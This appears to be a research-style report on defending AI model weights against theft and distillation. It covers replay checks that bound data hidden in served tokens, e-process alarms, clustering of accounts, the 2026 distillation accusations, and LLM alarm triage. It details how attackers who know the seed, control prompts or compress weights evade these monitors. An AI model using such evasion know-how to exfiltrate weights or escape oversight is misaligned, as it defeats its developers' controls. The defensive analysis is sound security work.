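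The replay check is useful even if nobody tries to steal the weights. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks. Replay could also expose an intruder who alters a model in GPU memory, as Stealthium did in its staged attack, because the verification server would still have the original weights. If the alteration affected only the answers to rare questions, replay would detect it only if the sample included one of those questions.

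### A limit on hidden data

Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most data an attacker could hide in an answer that passes the check, whatever method they used. If only one token is acceptable at a position, the server can't hide any data there. If two are acceptable, its choice between them can carry one bit. If 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, an answer can carry an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits if the server could pick any token in the vocabulary.

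The researchers used that 2 percent figure to simplify part of their theory. For their main results, they used a rule that puts every token into one of three classes. The rule first estimates how likely harmless noise was to produce the served token. If that likelihood is too low, the rule checks where the model ranked the token before adding the random numbers.

| Class | Likelihood under harmless noise | Model's own ranking | Most a token can carry |
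|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Above the threshold | Any | Depends on how many tokens would pass, often 0 bits |
| Suspicious | Below the threshold | Near the top, for example the first eight | 3 bits |
| Dangerous | Below the threshold | Lower | About 16 bits |

The ranking matters because the likelihood estimate is imperfect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it gave the worst possible score to about 1 in 1,000 tokens that an honest server had chosen correctly.

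The researchers tested the rule on four models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what the answers could otherwise carry. If a service sends out 1,000 GB of text a day, an attacker could hide less than 5 GB a day in it, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the results only slightly worse.

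The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate under 10^-2, or 1 percent, but its list of contributions gives 10^-2 percent, which is a hundred times lower. The lower figure appears to be right, because the paper's graphs give the rate in percent. At that rate, the rule wrongly classes about 1 in 10,000 harmless tokens as dangerous. Later alarm figures from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues for Llama-3.2-3B are consistent with this. They imply that about 4 of 250 harmless answers contained a token classed as dangerous, or roughly 1 token in 13,000. At 1 percent, most of the answers would have contained one.

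### What the limit assumes

Besides the single exit and the tamper-evident log, Rinberg and colleagues rely on several other assumptions:

- The verification server is honest and doesn't become a new way to steal the weights. It could be allowed to send out nothing except its verdicts.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which answers the server will check.
- Every message that leaves the inference server answers a message that came in.
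- The attacker has no side channel, such as the timing of messages.
- The attacker can't choose the random numbers.

The paper is inconsistent about whether outside attackers can set their own seeds. Its threat model allows this, but an appendix assumes that they can't and says the guarantees "degrade sharply" if an attacker controls the randomness. A company should probably follow the appendix and generate every seed itself.

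The 200-fold figure also comes from ordinary prompts. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, tested six models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that the slowdown fell to between 60-fold and 118-fold when the attacker controlled the prompts. Kezins recommends adjusting the threshold at each token according to the model's uncertainty. This study appears to be the only independent test of the method so far, as Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored the other three replay studies discussed here.

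A thief who compresses the weights 16-fold, as Brown and colleagues think possible, would need about 12 days instead of 200, or less than 4 days at the lower end of Kezins's range. Compressing customers' text doesn't help the defender, because lossless compression preserves the exact words and any data hidden in them. The limit is a theoretical maximum, though, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real attackers to achieve much less.

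### How many answers to check

A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day in messages of 2 KB sends 500 million messages. If 1 percent of them carry hidden data, 5 million messages a day are malicious. Checking 0.02 percent of all messages means replaying 100,000, of which about 1,000 will be malicious.

The defender may need to check far fewer messages. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that when 1 percent of messages are malicious, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one malicious message, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least 100.

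If replaying an answer takes between a third and a tenth of the computing time of generating it, checking 0.02 percent of traffic would take only about one GPU for every 15,000 to 50,000 that serve customers. Setting up the log and a separate, trusted server would probably cost more than the computing.

A thief could use fewer messages to lower the chance of being sampled, but would then move very little data. Using one message in a million, or 500 a day, the thief could take at most 1 MB a day, even if hidden data filled each of those messages. At that rate, a terabyte would take more than 2,700 years. But an encryption key fits in a single message, which has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of being checked.

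After sampling a malicious message, the defender still has to recognise it. The daily sample of 100,000 messages contains about 50 million tokens, at roughly four bytes of text per token. At one error per 10,000 tokens, the three-class rule would wrongly class about 5,000 tokens as dangerous every day. That is too many to investigate, so the defender has to combine evidence from many tokens before raising an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues left that step to each company.

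### Adding up evidence across answers

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues take that step with an e-process, the betting method described earlier, in which evidence grows only if traffic keeps departing from normal. They update the evidence once per answer, so they don't have to assume that the tokens within an answer are independent.

Counting the answers that contain a mismatch would not work well, because between 41 and 87 percent of harmless answers from the four models tested contained at least one. The method therefore also accounts for how clear the seed's choice was. Mismatches made up 10 to 40 percent of harmless tokens where the two leading totals were almost tied, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 where the gap was widest.

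They define seven margin events. Each occurs when an answer contains at least one mismatch at a position where the winning token led by at least a set amount. That amount ranges from zero for the first event to a little over 2 for the seventh. For Llama-3.2-3B, the first four amounts are 0, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.24. If a server sent "big" where "large" should have won by 0.4, that mismatch would trigger the first four events but not the other three.

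The method then works as follows:

1. Software runs 125 harmless answers and uses the gaps in them to set the amounts for the seven events.
2. It runs another 125 harmless answers and counts how often each event occurs. Because so small a sample could be misleading, it uses a cautious upper estimate of each rate, q.
3. For each event, the evidence starts at 1. After every new answer, the software multiplies it by E = 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier answers.
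4. The software averages the evidence for the seven events and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200.

Suppose an event occurs in 10 percent of harmless answers, so q = 0.1, and λ = 5. Each answer with the event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5, and each answer without it multiplies the evidence by 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. On harmless traffic, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the bets gain nothing on average. If an attack makes the event occur in half of all answers, the evidence for that event typically passes 200 after about 11 answers. If the other six events contribute nothing, this event has to reach 1,400 on its own, which takes about 14 answers.

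With an alarm level of 200, harmless traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever causing an alarm, provided the estimates of q are high enough. The researchers allow another 1 in 200 chance that the estimates are too low. The chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 1 percent, however long monitoring lasts.

### Results with and without the seed

The researchers simulated two kinds of attacker, one who didn't know the seed and one who did. Without the seed, an attacker can't tell which token should have won or by how much, so some of the mismatches they cause have wide gaps. An attacker who knows the seed can keep to near-ties, where harmless mismatches are common, but this leaves fewer places to hide data.

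The table shows how often the e-process detected each attack within 250 answers. For the attacker who knew the seed, the low rate was 0.007 to 0.010 bits per token, the middle rate was 0.017 to 0.026, and the high rate was 0.030 to 0.047, depending on the model.

| Model | Harmless tokens that mismatch | Seed unknown: median answers to alarm (all attacks caught) | Seed known: caught at low, middle and high rates |
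|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

There were no false alarms on harmless traffic for any model. The attacker without the seed also hid three to four times as much data per token as the other attacker did at the high rate, which must account for part of the difference in detection.

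The method largely failed on two of the four models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and they had three to four times as many harmless mismatches as the other two. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't conclude that this design caused the failure, because the four models also differ in other ways.

On a service of the size described above, the undetected high-rate attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B would leak a little under 1 GB a day if the intruder controlled every answer. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take almost three years, or about 66 days if the copy were compressed 16-fold.

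For comparison, the researchers also ran Rinberg and colleagues' three-class rule as a hard alarm that fired at the first dangerous token. It fired on 98 to 100 percent of harmless streams of 250 answers. It never fired on the attack without the seed, because that attack used only tokens that the model ranked highly, which the rule classed as suspicious at worst. The test isn't quite fair, because Rinberg and colleagues designed the rule to limit how much an attacker could hide, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 tokens was bound to produce an alarm somewhere in 50,000 tokens. But it shows that a company can't use the rule as an alarm without pooling the evidence in some way.

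### How far the tests carry over to a real service

The evidence for the low false-alarm rate is weaker than the number of test streams suggests. The researchers tested 1,000 harmless streams per model, but they made all of them by drawing repeatedly from the same 250 answers, so any rare kind of harmless answer missing from those 250 was never tested. The 1 percent guarantee comes from a mathematical proof that assumes future traffic resembles the calibration traffic.

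The small calibration set also makes the method less sensitive. If none of 125 harmless answers triggers an event, the cautious estimate of the event's rate in harmless answers is still 5.6 percent. The method would therefore never build up evidence from the event if an attack triggered it in 5 percent of answers. With no events in 1,250 harmless answers, the estimate would fall to about 0.6 percent. A company could easily generate many thousands of calibration answers.

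The servers in the experiment also handled one request at a time, while a commercial server handles many together in varying batches. Rinberg and colleagues consider this variation the most common source of rounding noise, so harmless mismatches may well be more frequent in production, which would make an attack harder to detect.

Recalibrating after each change to the serving software raises the risk of false alarms, because the 1 percent guarantee covers only one calibration and the monitoring that follows it. A company that recalibrated every week could face up to about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, though the true figure would probably be much lower. The company also has to be sure that no intruder is present while it calibrates, or hidden data becomes part of the baseline.

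The published method would also be slow to detect an attack that starts late. It sets λ from the share of all earlier answers that triggered the event, and places no bet while that share is below q. Suppose q is 10 percent and the service has run cleanly for 10,000 checked answers, 5 percent of which triggered the event. If an attack then triggered it in half of all answers, the method wouldn't place its first bet until another 1,250 answers had been checked. This delay didn't arise in the experiments because every attack began with the first answer. A company could probably fix this by setting λ from recent answers only, since the proof allows any rule that relies on past answers and keeps λ within its cap.

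Someone also has to decide which answers to monitor as one stream. If 10,000 servers share the 500 million daily messages, checking 0.02 percent of them covers about 10 answers per server per day. With a separate monitor for each server, a median of 6 to 14 checked answers before an alarm would take roughly half a day to a day and a half. But if each of the 10,000 monitors has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm over its lifetime, together they could produce up to 100 false alarms. A single monitor for the whole fleet would avoid this, but answers from one compromised server would make up only a ten-thousandth of its evidence.

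A companion paper by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, due in December 2026, addresses part of the calibration problem. It sets separate thresholds for places where the model is certain and places where it isn't, so that harmless tokens cause false alarms equally often in both. Kezins recommends something similar. The paper also adds a test for individual answers, but that test controls errors only if the data are checked once, while the e-process controls them however many times the data are checked.

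### Keeping the seed secret

Detection worked much better when the attacker didn't know the seed, so a company could try to keep the seed away from the inference server. A small separate machine could choose the tokens, so that the server calculates the scores but never sees the random numbers. Or a trusted system could release the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous token. Rinberg and colleagues think the extra computing would be minor compared with running the model, although the setup would need careful engineering. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues are more cautious and don't assume that a seed would stay secret if an intruder took over the whole server.

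Two easier precautions are to stop customers from setting their own seeds and to stop returning the model's token probabilities with each answer. The accomplice in the simulated attacks needed those probabilities to recover the hidden data. Without them, an attacker could still recover it with a slower method that needs only the text.

### What replay leaves open

Many companies speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The verification server must also reproduce the drafting and acceptance rules. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give an attacker more choices. Karvonen et al. and Rinberg et al. both describe how replay could handle speculative decoding, but neither group has tested it.

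Small secrets can still leak even when every answer is checked. At the highest leak rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 32-byte encryption key would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

Replay also can't reveal an intruder who only wants to use the model. Someone who runs queries with stolen credentials or collects answers to train a competing model receives genuine answers, which will match their replays.

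## Detecting campaigns spread across many accounts

Replay checks can't expose a distillation campaign, so the company has to look for it in the gateway log and the account records, where the attacker can spread the evidence across many accounts. Suppose each account is limited to 1,000 requests a day. An attacker who sends 50 requests a day from each of 10,000 accounts gets 500,000 answers a day without coming near the limit. If the company lowers the limit to 50, it blocks many ordinary customers, and the attacker can open more accounts.

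### What pooling adds

Suppose a service has a million accounts and one campaign controls 10,000 of them. The company measures how many standard deviations each account's weekly use is from normal, and the campaign's accounts average 0.1 above normal. An alarm set at 3 standard deviations above normal would flag 0.135 percent of honest accounts and 0.187 percent of the campaign's. Analysts would receive about 1,355 flagged accounts, about 19 of them from the campaign, with nothing to tell them apart.

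Adding accounts together works like adding days together in a CUSUM test, because random variation grows only with the square root of the number added. For the campaign's 10,000 accounts, the excess is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 100, so the excess is 10 standard deviations. For all million accounts, the excess is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is also 1,000. Honest traffic exceeds 1 standard deviation about one week in six.

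| Group tested | Accounts in the group | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign exactly | 10,000 | 10 |
| Half of the campaign | 5,000 | 7.1 |
| The campaign and 10,000 honest accounts | 20,000 | 7.1 |
| The campaign and 90,000 honest accounts | 100,000 | 3.2 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The grouping can therefore be fairly sloppy and still work, but the company does have to find a group.

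These figures assume that honest accounts vary independently, but their activity is slightly correlated because customers share holidays, exam dates and product launches. A correlation of just 0.001 between every pair of accounts in the campaign's group would more than triple the random variation, and the campaign would stand out by 3 standard deviations instead of 10.

### Finding the group

A company could look for groups in the following way:

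1. Collect links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, similar registration details, a common network address or activity that starts and stops at the same times. Rare links should count for more. A card that three accounts share is strong evidence, while an address that 5,000 customers of a mobile operator share is almost worthless.
2. Compare the prompts. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two accounts that keep sending near-identical prompts get another link.
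3. Join accounts whose links are strong enough, and treat each connected set as a cluster. A single bad link can merge two unrelated clusters, so it is safer to require links of at least two kinds.
4. Test each cluster for unusual behaviour, using a measurement that played no part in forming it.
5. Raise the alarm level to allow for the number of clusters tested.

The fourth step prevents a circular result. If the company took a million honest accounts, picked the 10,000 busiest and then tested whether that group was unusually busy, the group would stand out by about 266 standard deviations. Clustering accounts by payment card avoids this problem when the test measures volume.

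The fifth step is necessary because some clusters will look odd by chance. If the company tests 10,000 honest clusters a week at 3 standard deviations, it gets 13 or 14 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a week below 1 percent, it can use a Bonferroni correction, which divides that 1 percent among the clusters. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of one in a million, and the alarm level rises to about 4.75 standard deviations. The full campaign still far exceeds that level, but a campaign whose accounts are each 0.1 standard deviations above normal now needs about 2,260 accounts to reach it in one week. Detecting smaller campaigns would require a cumulative test on each cluster over several weeks.

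### Resellers, offices and popular tools

A cluster of linked accounts isn't necessarily a distillation campaign. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its models in China, so customers there use "transfer stations", proxies that forward requests and hide where they came from. According to Lawfare, their customers include professors, students, developers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Payment and network links might correctly identify all of one reseller's accounts, but most of the people using them may not be training a model. Anthropic might still close the accounts for breaking its terms, but it shouldn't count them all as distillation accounts.

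Office workers can look like a coordinated campaign because they share a network address, a company card and working hours. Comparing prompts can also falsely link thousands of strangers, because a coding tool may attach the same long instructions to every user's question. The AI company can remove templates it recognises before comparing prompts, but a campaign's own template may be the best evidence of the campaign.

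Comparing prompts also means storing them and searching across customers. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), observed that no detector of model copying at the time combined evidence from different users, so all were vulnerable to attackers with many accounts. They warned that logging everyone's queries together would create a new leak, since a user could learn something about other people's queries from how the detector reacted to their own. A company that has promised not to keep prompts has to rely on payment, network and timing data.

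### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most specific public figures. The company accused three Chinese AI developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Signals Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
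| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

The average is about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic doesn't give the period, but over a month that would be 22 a day, which is normal for a programmer. But Moonshot's exchanges came through hundreds of accounts, so each must have handled thousands, far more than the average. Anthropic found that campaign harder to recognise because it used several types of account.

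Most of the signals in the table are links between accounts or links to a known company, but the content of the prompts also helped. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which could come from any business customer. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Honest customers also try new models, so a switch is weak evidence alone, but it is stronger evidence if a whole cluster of accounts switches together.

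*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) summarises figures from a later Anthropic report, published in September 2026, on two campaigns. The larger campaign collected more than 151 million exchanges in three months through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 470 per account per day. Anthropic linked the accounts by a fixed prompt they all used, though an alarm on each account's volume might also have caught many of them. The other campaign, a relay that passed on real customers' requests, sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is about six per account per day, so only the relay was clearly low-rate for each account.

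On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the campaigns have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. They recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare records, because a campaign split among them may look small to each one.

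The first five indicators below come from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), and the last from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The second column gives a possible innocent explanation for each.

| Indicator in the advisory | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
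| Use around the clock with no idle periods | An automated agent, or a team in several time zones |
| A new subscription that quickly reaches maximum use | A customer moving over from a competitor |
| An unusual ratio of subscriptions to usage | A small team with a heavily automated product |
| Coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts | A business that spreads its own work for reliability |
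| Sudden changes in identifying metadata | Travel, a new network or a software update |
| Thousands to millions of queries on one topic | A large benchmark, or a specialised product |

None of these would be enough to accuse a customer, but several in one cluster would be much harder to explain. The agencies also advise companies to alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers and have no way to know.

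All of these reports come from companies and governments with an interest in the dispute. Anthropic competes with the developers it accused, and it used the February post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Neither that post nor the agencies' published indicators include a false-alarm rate. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The discrepancy may be due to careless editing, but readers can't check the underlying evidence.

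Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that distillation is common in legitimate work and that American AI companies also face lawsuits over copying other people's material.

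### Detectors that use only the queries

If a campaign's accounts don't share cards or addresses, the company has to rely on their queries. Early academic detectors examined one account at a time. PRADA, from 2019, checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow the pattern expected of an ordinary user, and SEAT, from 2021, looks for pairs of unusually similar queries. Both came from research on image models.

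In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested PRADA and SEAT on text queries. PRADA, run with its original procedure, flagged 51.6 percent of honest users and 49.0 percent of attackers, slightly worse than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3 percent of honest users and 15.0 percent of attackers. Each attacker kept all their queries in one account, which should be easier to detect than a campaign spread across many.

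Their own detector ignores accounts and compares a batch of 1,500 incoming queries with past honest queries. It uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

discrepancy = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the old batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both batches have an internal similarity of 0.30 and the similarity between them is also 0.30, the discrepancy is zero. If the similarity between them drops to 0.25, the discrepancy rises to 0.10. The company sets the alarm level by comparing honest batches with each other, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

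The detector flagged 0.3 percent of honest batches. It caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7 percent of batches when the share was a tenth, and 59 percent when it was a twentieth. Large batches were essential for detection. In a smaller test on five of the fourteen attack settings, the detector caught only 1.2 percent of attacks when batches held 100 queries and a twentieth of them came from an attacker.

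On a large service, even a huge campaign would make up far less than a twentieth of all traffic. The 151 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report come to about 1.7 million a day, or a third of one percent of the traffic on a service that handles 500 million messages a day. Such a service would also fill over 330,000 batches of 1,500 messages each day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent, about 1,000 batches of legitimate traffic would trigger alarms daily. The test is therefore better suited to clusters that the company has already found.

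Liu and colleagues also measured what happens when the supposedly honest records already contain a campaign. When attackers supplied 5 percent of those records, the detector learned the mixture as normal, so it flagged 62.7 percent of honest batches and only 0.3 percent of batches with the same attacker share.

Khilar tried to find the group from the queries themselves. The study used a public collection of real chatbot conversations and added 50 simulated campaign accounts, which together sent about 1,640 queries a week. Each campaign account sent as many queries as a typical user. The detector works in four steps:

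1. It summarises the topics of each account's queries as a list of numbers.
2. It subtracts what was normal over the previous four weeks.
3. It looks for a set of accounts whose topics have moved in the same direction.
4. It scores that set and compares the score with the highest-scoring groups from past weeks.

Comparing the score with scores from past weeks corrects for the search, because the software searched those weeks in the same way. It also allows for honest users whose activity is correlated, such as students with the same homework.

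Khilar fixed the design and then tested it on 17 weeks of data not used to develop it. Three versions caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 percent. In earlier weeks, detectors that judged each account alone had caught 1 percent or less. When the campaign accounts also sent ordinary questions, two of the three versions caught nothing. The third, which considers only the direction each account has moved and not the distance, still caught 50 to 96 percent.

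The campaign made up between about a tenth and half of the accounts in these tests, a much larger share than it would on a commercial service. When its share was 2.5 percent or less, no version combined a low false-alarm rate with useful detection. This was partly because one of the detectors picked the wrong accounts in larger simulated populations, even though the true set of campaign accounts would still have scored high enough to trigger an alarm.

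Payment or network links could identify some of a campaign's accounts as a starting point. When Khilar gave the software 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, it found 96 to 100 percent of the campaign's full set. Khilar chose the alarm level with knowledge of the test data and assumed that the campaign's size was known, so a real company should expect to find a smaller share. The result is still the best argument for combining the two kinds of evidence.

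The method can't distinguish copying a model from testing one. The most robust version flagged harmless groups of ten accounts working through a standard set of maths problems every week. A campaign that grew slowly during the calibration weeks cut that version's detection rate from 98 to 32 percent.

Any test of this kind also has a mathematical limit. If an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the company accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, it can detect the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. If α is 1 percent and such a group appears in one week out of five, the limit is 5 percent. A relay may behave almost like an honest group because its requests come from real people, though Khilar didn't simulate one.

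In the study, campaigns that escaped detection by every version improved the copying model at most 42 percent as much as an easily detected campaign did. This result comes from one very small model and one maths test. The study is a single-author preprint, but Khilar released the code and a record of 184 predictions, 74 of which failed.

Khilar also suggests an active test for suspicious clusters, which would take about three months. The company would slow a cluster's accounts in randomly chosen weeks and check whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82 to 98 percent of the time.

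### Stolen keys

Stolen API keys belong to real customers with payment records and months of history, so checks at registration don't help detect their misuse. But that history gives the company a baseline for each key, which it doesn't have for a newly opened fraudulent account.

A thief doesn't know what a stolen key can do, so the first calls will probably be exploratory. They might list the available models, send a very short request to see whether the key works, or try a model that the key isn't allowed to use. A customer's finished software has little need to do any of this. The gateway log may show a few small calls from a new network address, some of them refused, before the volume rises. The American agencies list a change in identifying metadata as a sign of distillation, and it is also a sign of a stolen key.

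Request volume is a poor signal if the thief stays cautious. Suppose a customer sends 100 requests a day with a standard deviation of 20, and the thief adds 10. In the earlier example, the CUSUM test took about 29 days to detect a shift of this size, half a standard deviation. But if the customer's software always calls from the same two addresses, ten calls from a third stand out on the first day. The company can then compare these unexplained calls across customers. If 400 keys all start being used from the same unfamiliar network, one thief or one reseller probably has them all.

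Customers whose staff travel, or whose software runs on rented machines with changing addresses, would cause many false alarms. A company could let customers restrict a key to certain networks and models, so that a thief's first call from another network or to another model would be refused.

Outsiders, not checks like these, exposed the contractors' unauthorised use of Anthropic's models, which lasted several weeks, and the ShadowRay attacks, which had run for about seven months.

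### Copied behaviour and stolen weights

A distiller gets only an imitation of the original model and never accesses the weights, so most defences against weight theft don't apply.

Account clustering carries over to one kind of weight theft, in which the thief hides pieces of the weights in served answers. The thief needs accounts to receive those answers, up to 200,000 in the theft-time model of Brown and colleagues, and these accounts can share payment cards, addresses and active hours just as a distiller's can. Prompt topics are less useful because answers on any topic can carry hidden data, though answers to prompts written to make the model uncertain could carry more.

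Hiding weights in answers would take far more traffic than distillation. At 2 KB per answer, the 151 million exchanges in the largest campaign come to about 300 GB of text. If a tenth of that text could carry hidden data, the most that Brown and colleagues assume, the campaign could move about half of a one-terabyte model compressed 16-fold. If replay checks limited hidden data to half a percent, the campaign could move only 1.5 GB, and the thief would need about 40 such campaigns to take the whole compressed model. A company that finds a suspicious cluster of accounts can also replay a much larger share of that cluster's answers than it could for all users.

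## Turning alarms into detection and response

A company that runs all these detectors will get more alarms than its staff can read. In the earlier base-rate example, a system that logs 10 million events a day raised about 10,000 false alarms and 10 real ones. A second check that rejects 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 90 percent of the real ones would leave about 100 false alarms and 9 real ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be real instead of one in a thousand.

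The 99 percent figure has to come from a test on the original detector's false alarms. A check that rejects 99 percent of ordinary events may reject a much smaller share of these, because whatever caused the original detector's errors may cause the same errors in the check. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 false alarms come from mislabelled backup jobs, and both the detector and the check rely on the label. The check keeps all 500, plus 1 percent of the other 9,500, so 595 false alarms remain. Another check that relies on the same label would still leave about 500.

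The second check on an alarm should use a different log, ideally one written by a different system, because two models trained on the same gateway log would probably raise false alarms at the same time. For example, a company could follow up an alarm about outbound traffic by looking for unexplained reads of the weights. A product launch raises traffic and starts more servers, but each new server has a job record that explains why it read the weights.

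Requiring two detectors to agree also means missing some real intrusions, in this case one in ten. Some alarms, such as those raised when someone opens a decoy file, are strong enough to go straight to a person.

### Joining weak signals over months

Alarms too weak to investigate alone can still be useful if software adds them up for each account or machine. Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts and watches for eight kinds of mildly odd event, such as a login at an unusual hour or a connection to a new address. Over six months, each kind happens to 5 percent of uncompromised accounts and 50 percent of compromised ones. If each kind of event raises at most one alarm per account, there will be about 4,000 alarms, and a single compromised account will produce about four of them.

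Suppose the alarm fires only when an account has had at least four of the eight kinds of odd event. In six months it will fire on three or four uncompromised accounts and has a 64 percent chance of catching the compromised one, so roughly one alarm in seven is real. The same rule applied week by week would catch almost nothing, because a patient intruder rarely causes four odd events in one week. Even the fast intrusion at Hugging Face included a quiet day, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

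The calculation assumes that odd events on honest accounts are independent. But an employee who changes teams may get new hours, machines and permissions at once. If 100 employees change teams in six months, they could cause up to 100 more false alarms, so the software also needs the company's record of job changes.

The events take little storage space. At 500 bytes each, 10 million events a day come to about 1.8 TB a year. Customers' text takes far more, since a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day would have to store 365 TB a year.

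Text is also more sensitive. *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, a chapter of a security checklist from the non-profit OWASP, recommends recording details such as the user, model version and token count of each request, but not the prompt or answer by default. This conflicts with replay checks, which need both. One compromise is to store the text for a few days, replay a sample, and then keep only the results and the other details. The company would then have less material for investigating a distillation campaign that it discovers months later.

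Joining records creates privacy problems, because months of logins can show when an employee sleeps, travels or is ill. According to a copy of *SI-4 System Monitoring*, a control from the US standards agency NIST, matching records between systems can create links with unintended consequences, and organisations should assess those risks. A company could limit the harm by joining records under code numbers and revealing a name only when the combined score is high.

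### Triage by language models

A language model can do the initial triage of alarms. It searches the logs for activity related to each alarm, then closes the alarm or passes it to an analyst with a written reason. Passing on a harmless alarm wastes some of the analyst's time, but if the model closes a real one, nobody may ever look at it again.

Models judge alarms well when they are given the relevant evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 98 percent of alarms correctly on one dataset and 97 percent on a second, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 75 and 51 percent. The second dataset contained only five real attacks, and GPT-5 caught four of them. Each test included a recording of the network traffic, so the models didn't have to choose which data to examine.

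The results were much worse when models had to find the evidence themselves. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of logs from a staged attack and tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alarms, of which 225 came from the attack. They tried five common ways of organising the model's work. The simplest, which allowed up to three searches before a decision, performed best but missed 40.4 percent of the attack alarms. The most elaborate, in which the model generated questions to check its own work, missed 70.2 percent and used more than six times as much text.

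The models tended to treat an empty search as proof that no attack had occurred. One design closed 98.6 percent of attack alarms when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3 percent when they found some. This would be especially harmful with a slow intrusion, because the related events may be months away from the alarm. Asking the model to review its own decisions also made the results worse. In one design the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and in another it corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

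Tsegai and colleagues then built a system with three roles. An investigator gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A challenger, which can't see the investigator's private reasoning, looks for contradictions and missing evidence. A judge then decides or asks for another round, and it can close an alarm only if there is positive evidence of harmless activity or the search was thorough enough. The system missed 7 of 225 attack alarms (3.1 percent) and passed 18.4 percent of all alarms to analysts. Based on the published scores, only about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alarms were passed on. At that rate, about 120 of the 10,000 daily false alarms in the example would reach analysts.

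That is almost exactly the 99 percent check a company would want, but the test was easier than it looks. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alarms and none of the harmless ones. A filter that passed on only the alarms from those two rules would have missed five attack alarms and raised no false ones, slightly better than the new system. Nobody could have known to choose that filter in advance, but the attack was mostly noisy scanning, so the result is weak evidence about subtle attacks. The researchers also designed the system after studying failures on the same alarms. Newer models may do better than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025.

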